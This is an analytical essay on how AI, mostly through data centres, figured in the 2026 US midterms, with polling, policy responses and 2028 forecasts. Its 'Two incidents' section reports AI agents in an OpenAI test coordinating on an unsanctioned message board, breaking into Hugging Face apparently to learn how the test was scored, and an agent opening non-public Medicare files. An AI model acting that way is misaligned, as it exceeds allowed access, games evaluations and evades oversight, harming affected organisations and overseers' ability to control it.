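Democrats gained seven Senate seats, according to projections in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). About 4 in 10 voters said they had meant their vote for Congress as opposition to Trump, PBS News reported, and about 6 in 10 disapproved of how he was doing his job. In a year like that, most losing candidates are Republicans, so anything Republicans have in common will look like the cause of their defeat.

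Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This does not show that supporting AI hurt them, because many of the Republicans who kept their seats may also have been boosters. The average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 on data centres, which is on the booster side. If most Republicans are boosters, most defeated Republicans will be too. A more useful analysis would compare boosters and sceptics in similar districts.

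*Reason* makes the strongest case that data centres moved votes. It points to the ballot measures and the exit poll, and argues that anger over data centres fed the wider anger about prices. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. *Reason* suggests that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less to distinguish them. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, was calling for restrictions by late October and still lost. The gap between Democrats is at least as likely to reflect which campaigns ran the ads. Tech Oversight found technology ads in 86% of the closest Senate races, where candidates win by smaller margins whatever their ads say. However, operatives in both parties had told the *New York Post* before the election that the message was performing poorly.

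Lundry thinks this was an election about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see and vote against. This view fits the polls better. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed data centres and still voted Republican. A Republican who dislikes data centres but votes for Husted is giving other issues more weight.

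Brown beat Husted by about 223,000 votes, so data centres decided the Ohio race only if they moved around one voter in forty from Husted to Brown, or brought out a larger number of new Democratic voters. After $28 million of unanswered ads, that is possible. CBS News (2026) reported that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown, but he also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly, and these groups often overlap. In Texas, Talarico won by 12 points, so data centres would have had to move about one voter in sixteen to decide the race. A better test would follow Stokes's study of Ontario and compare how the vote changed in places with a planned data centre and in similar places without one.

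### Bills, corruption and catastrophe

The way a politician frames a problem implies who is to blame and what should be done. Tech Oversight reviewed ads about technology companies and data centres in 136 races for the House, the Senate and governorships, and Democratic campaigns ran such ads in 125 of them. The most common frame tied the companies and data centres either to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington.

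The cost-of-living ads blamed tech companies for high bills. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said Big Tech's data centres were raising residents' bills. David Crowley, who won the governorship of Wisconsin, called to "make them pay" while the words "Big Tech" appeared on the screen. The corruption ads accused politicians of giving the industry tax breaks in return for money. One in North Carolina attacked Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC, using the industry's spending against the candidate it was meant to help.

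Other ads promised to protect children online or accused insurers of using AI to deny people health care. Some warned about the dangers of AI, but Tech Oversight does not count these, partly because of its search terms. It searched broadcast ad captions and Google's and Meta's political ad libraries for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". The search would have missed an ad about losing control of AI, or about AI taking jobs, unless the ad also used one of the search phrases. Readers therefore cannot use the review to compare the number of ads that mentioned catastrophe with the number that mentioned electricity bills.

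Other evidence suggests that the ratio was very small. AdImpact recorded $173 million of ads on data centres, and Greenwood (2026) reported in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about them by late September. The winning platforms in Texas were about tax exemptions and building permits. Even among voters' worries about data centres, all the harms of AI together came to 15%. The Manhattan primary is the only race in which two leading candidates are known to have campaigned on AI safety, although the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, early enough for anyone to use in a general election ad.

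Candidates had little to gain from raising the graver risks against an opponent. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress held similar positions on average on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Data centres were the only one of its five subjects on which party predicted a member's position, with Democrats averaging 1.97 and Republicans 3.64. A Democrat who attacked a Republican for supporting data centres was usually describing a real difference, and could promise something that a governor or council had the power to do. On the loss of human control, the two candidates' stated views would often have been much alike, and a Democrat who raised the issue would have had to say what she would do about it.

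## When voters will turn to the gravest AI risks, and in what terms

AI became an election issue in 2026, mostly through data centres. That doesn't mean voters will also turn to the gravest risks, which are a loss of human control over advanced AI or a catastrophe that it causes. People can vote against a candidate because of their electricity bills without supporting safety tests on new models.

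Most Americans say they worry about these risks. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

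Hardly anyone votes on the gravest AI risks. In an open-ended *New York Times*/Siena poll question in October, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. The first figure includes people angry about data centres, so the share voting on loss of control over AI must be smaller.

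### What each explanation predicts

If voters do not reward prevention, candidates will not campaign on a catastrophe that has not happened, however worried people say they are. Voters would turn to the issue after an incident that hurt them or cost them money, and they would focus mostly on blame and compensation. Australia will be an early test because its Labor government has promised an AI safety regulator and must hold an election by May 2028.

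If the parties are avoiding the subject, voters' worry should start to affect their votes once one party takes a distinct position on the gravest risks and campaigns on it, even if nothing new has happened with AI. A presidential primary seems the most likely place for this, because candidates who agree on most things need ways to stand out. But they may also converge, as in Manhattan's 2026 primary, where both leading candidates favoured AI safety rules.

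The idea that attention needs an event and a ready solution can already be tested with evidence from 2026. If it is right, serious incidents should have moved the polls, and new rules should have followed wherever officials had some prepared.

If organised interests keep the subject quiet, places without an AI industry are likely to act first. But the industry has sent politicians mixed messages. OpenAI's chief executive backed a call for a slowdown in September, while its president was a leading donor to a super PAC that fights state AI laws.

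### Two incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

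The other incident happened earlier, in June, but became public later. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

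Both were weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. They were sudden and unusual, and they revealed the possibility of greater harm, but few voters could feel any harm. Most people have probably never heard of Hugging Face. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that the Medicare files held aggregated statistics, that the agent had seen no individual's medical data, and that the impact was "relatively minor". Birkland's definition also requires officials and the public to learn of an event at the same time, but they did not learn of the breach together. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described emails and texts showing further delays within the government.

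### Movement in the polls

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks people whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks or the other way round. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the share choosing the risks rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026. In November, seven weeks after Albanese disclosed the breach, it was 65%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Nearly all the increase therefore came before the breach, and the final one-point rise could be due to chance. The question would miss some movement, because people who already thought the risks greater could not say they now thought them much greater.

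American polls show no jump either. In July, 2% of adults named technology or AI as the topic they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and in October 3% called AI the top national problem. The questions differ, but a response anything like the one to Fukushima, when 41% of people in Baden-Württemberg named nuclear power among their state's main problems, would still be visible.

Worry did grow in some countries during September, but the heads of several AI companies also warned that month that development was moving too fast. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in a week full of such warnings, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Neither poll can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents or of a longer trend. The warnings may well have mattered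 more, because a company asking for limits on its own product is easier to understand than a break-in during a test.

### Campaign speech after the incidents

At least one campaign did raise the gravest risk. Hashim and colleagues describe a Montana ad in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promised that his party would call the heads of AI companies before Congress if it won the House.

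Most campaigns preferred subjects closer to voters' daily lives. The Democrats' House campaign committee publishes suggested messages on its website, where outside groups that cannot legally coordinate with it can read them. Hashim and colleagues found that almost half of the messages for key races mentioned AI or data centres, usually to attack Republicans who had backed tax breaks for developers. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, ran ads about his lawsuit against OpenAI.

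### What governments did next

Less than seven weeks after the disclosure, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents promptly. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm without taking reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

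The government was already preparing most of this. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) describes the measures as part of upcoming AI safety legislation, and an existing public body, the AI Safety Institute, would do the testing. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the breach gave ministers an occasion to announce, and apparently toughen, proposals officials were already working on. Voters played little part, so a focusing event can evidently influence a government without influencing the public. Birkland's definition allows for this by including policymakers. However, Parliament still has to pass the laws, and ministers may lose interest before it does, since Albanese himself called the direct effects of the breach minor.

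The strongest US legal response to the Hugging Face break-in was a lawsuit, and Congress passed no legislation on the matter. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

Crenson's method can be used to compare Australia, which has no company at the frontier of AI, with the United States, which has most of them. If industry holds governments back, Australia should move towards compulsory rules more quickly, and it has. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has gone further than most American states. Albanese's party also has a large majority in the lower house, which makes any law easier to pass than in Congress.

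Officials in both countries described incidents in which AI agents had acted outside human control as corporate negligence. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". By comparing the computer to a gun, Burke held the company responsible and left aside whether anyone can control such systems. A minister can explain negligence in a sentence, and courts already know how to apply it.

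### Action ahead of the voters

Before either incident became public, the US government had begun to intervene in the release of AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported in October that the Commerce Department had gone further, using export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its own models at the government's request.

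On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

People in the industry had been asking for more. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to support an international effort to find ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The laws would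 also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

All this happened while a tiny fraction of voters ranked AI as their top issue. One could conclude that governments can address the gravest risks without voters' attention, and ozone is the best precedent. As with CFCs, only a handful of companies make the most powerful models, and the leaders of several have publicly asked for rules. Electoral attention might even make agreement harder, since negotiators compromise more easily when neither side is campaigning on the subject.

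### Why commitments may not last

A voluntary commitment holds only while the companies and the president want it to. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted 15 months. Companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House that year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average score was only a little over half. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders cannot rely on promises they have no way to check.

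Competition makes such promises harder to keep. Hashim and colleagues quote Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who welcomed Amodei's proposal but complained that Anthropic seemed unwilling to slow down on its own. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, urged Anthropic or OpenAI to stop anyway, though he conceded that "unilateral pauses can't hold for long". Anthropic went public in November, so it now has shareholders who may object to a pause.

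The administration could also stop using its power over model releases as quickly as it has used it. Officials made a company withdraw a model in June, and the model returned within three weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If voters cannot see what a government does to prevent harm, they cannot reward that work and will not notice if it stops.

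Public opinion on an issue can have some force even when few people vote on it, though it seems better at blocking unpopular laws than at getting popular ones passed. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed American voters three times in 2025 about proposals to override state AI laws and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. That may help to explain the Senate's lopsided vote against such a proposal that July, although hardly anyone was choosing a candidate based on AI. Senators could easily imagine an opponent's ad accusing them of voting to stop states from protecting children. The same opinion did not produce a federal safety law, probably because no senator had to cast a visible vote against one.

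### The technology's pace and the electoral calendar

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

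The next presidential election is 24 months after the midterms. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times between the two elections, a roughly hundredfold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

This extends a trend and is not a forecast. Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference, as the table shows. The second row assumes the pace implied by METR's rough figures of about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, although the tasks changed in between. The third row uses the doubling time of about seven months that METR estimated in 2025 from the previous six years.

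| Doubling time | Doublings by November 2028 | Growth | Horizon, in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100 times | 69 |
| 4.2 months | 5.7 | about 52 times | 35 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11 times | 7 |

A longer time horizon also does not translate directly into danger. The horizon is measured on tasks with checkable answers, and models fail half their attempts at tasks of that length. A model that can work alone for weeks gives people fewer natural points to check it, but the same progress could produce better monitoring tools.

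Even so, the calculation matters for campaigns. At the fastest pace, the horizon would be about 12 working weeks at the first primaries in early 2028 and 69 on election day. More than four-fifths of the increase by then would come after candidates had written their platforms and started debating. Incidents that nobody can yet describe could therefore determine how candidates discuss AI in the autumn campaign. If voters then chose a president who wanted new laws, that president would take office in January 2029, when the horizon would be more than 160 times its 2026 level on the same trend.

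Public attention has not risen with this curve so far. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the horizon grew from about an hour to more than a day, but the share of Americans who put AI first never exceeded 3%.

### Will AI lead the 2028 campaign?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote the day after the midterms that AI would be the number-one issue of 2028, though nobody yet knew in what form (Lehane 2026, *Special Edition*). He has an interest in presenting AI as a transformation that the country must manage, with his company helping to write the agenda. He compares 2028 to 1932, when industrialisation had remade American life. But most Americans in 1932 were voting about the Depression, which had left nearly a quarter of the workforce unemployed. If 2028 resembles 1932, voters will treat AI as an unemployment issue.

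Beeton (2026) also expects something similar, but on different grounds. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* calls AI a threshold issue, one on which a Democratic candidate must satisfy voters before they will consider anything else. Beeton points to the scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after an affair with a woman whom US officials had identified as a Chinese spy, and returned within two weeks after pressure from President Trump. The scandal was sudden and had a recognisable villain in either party's account, but it concerned spying and corruption rather than whether people can control AI.

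Hashim and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that AI was not the main issue of the midterms but that 2028 might be different, as the technology's economic effects start to appear. They also cite Brad Carson, the leader of Public First, who argued that politics depends on bringing together small groups of intense voters. Gun control and abortion have long worked this way, but on both issues the parties took opposite sides and organisations told members how their representatives had voted. The groups funded by AI companies argue that people do not dislike AI enough for it to change votes, and so far the October polls support this.

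AI as a whole has a fair chance of being a leading issue in 2028. Loss of control over AI is much less prominent now, and it is unlikely to become a leading issue unless an incident harms identifiable people or a candidate makes it a central theme.

### What likely candidates have said

Vice President JD Vance has the fullest record among Republicans. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists four priorities from his February 2025 speech in Paris: keeping America's lead, resisting excessive regulation, preventing ideological censorship, and making sure workers benefit. He also said that AI would never replace human beings. When company leaders asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", because he suspected large firms wanted rules that would shut out small ones. This position treats warnings of catastrophe as a business tactic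 and lets a Republican attack AI companies and oppose regulating them in the same speech.

In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed state protections for children who use AI and limits on what data centres could add to residents' bills, despite Trump's efforts to stop states from regulating AI.

Among Democrats, Kamala Harris addressed the gravest risks as vice president, in a speech in London in November 2023. She acknowledged the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons but asked her audience to count everyday harms as existential too, such as a faulty algorithm that cancels an old man's health plan. Gavin Newsom has the most relevant record because he alone has had to decide on legislation about the gravest risks. He vetoed one California bill on catastrophic harm and signed a milder one. Pete Buttigieg argued in a 2025 essay that the country was underreacting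 to AI, and he emphasised its effects on work and society. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has concentrated on data centres. None of the four has made the loss of human control the main reason to act.

### Jobs, children, prices or catastrophe

The candidates' choices fit what voters say they want. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked which changes people would most like to see in America, 65% chose changes to basic economic needs, such as cheaper groceries, and 27% chose changes to the kind of country it is, such as protecting rights. Among Trump voters, 71% chose economic needs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured driverless trucks running day and night along the motorway near his home, which is much easier to picture than an AI system escaping its makers.

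*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

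Voters can therefore worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but the weights they give to issues when voting add up to 1 in the loss formula, so more weight on one issue means less on the others. A campaign could make voters more afraid of losing control of AI and still gain no votes if its opponent talked about rent and voters gave that more weight. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not votes, and the headlines they used did not come from a candidate with a party label.

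Blue Rose's video tests, in which populist messages about AI did well for Democrats, are more relevant, but they are weak evidence about catastrophe, which most of the party's ads don't mention. Misuse of AI might connect populist messages to catastrophic risk. The Quinnipiac University Poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A message about criminals or hostile governments with powerful AI gives voters someone to blame, and independent testing of models could help address both misuse and threats from AI itself.

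Climate campaigners, however, have learned to expect little from rewording their arguments. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found that arguments about jobs, health or community won no more support than the usual ones about the dangers of climate change.

A direct test would show each voter one of four ads for the same fictional candidate, about lost jobs, children, electricity bills or catastrophe, followed by an opponent's reply. Two weeks later, researchers would ask how people would vote and which laws they supported. The question about laws matters most to anyone worried about the gravest risks, because an ad about bills might win more votes without increasing support for testing advanced models.

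### Whether early attention would help

In *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (September 2026), the climate activist Bill McKibben urged Democrats to campaign against the dangers of AI, and saw a chance for someone to take a career-defining stance. The timing calculation supports this view, because a party that waits for a disaster may have very little time left to write a law. Early attention also gives companies and researchers a reason to develop remedies, as the prospect of regulation did with substitutes for CFCs. Politicians also find it harder to drop a promise they campaigned on than industry commitments they merely welcomed.

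The main argument against early attention is that it may turn a shared worry into a partisan one. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, so the gap opened because liberals became more worried. Prominent Democrats had said little about the subject for most of that period. As recently as February, *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) said that the left had largely refused to engage with it. By late October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described the party trying out the backlash against AI as a theme for the next presidential race. Conservative concern could still fall, as Republican concern about climate change did, once Democratic candidates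 talk about AI every day, particularly if Vance keeps calling the warnings a trick.

A second worry is that attention will produce visible remedies for the wrong problem. The local data-centre measures that voters passed in November do not change how models are tested. In Australia, the Medicare breach intensified scrutiny of data-centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), but refusing planning permission for a building there would not have stopped an American company's agent from opening the files. Defenders of these measures can argue that advanced AI needs enormous computing power, so enough local refusals might slow it down. That would take refusals in most places that could host a data centre, including other countries.

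The climate cases also suggest that an expensive remedy adopted in alarm can provoke a backlash that discredits the cause. A long national pause in AI development would be costly to investors and perhaps to workers, and a political rival could campaign on ending it.

The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet* (2026) argues that slowing development is unrealistic, but that governments can build the capacity to detect and report AI misbehaviour. Reporting rules would not stop a dangerous system, but they would let officials and the public hear of an incident at nearly the same time, while there is still time to act. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the June breach. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by nearly 80% in that time.
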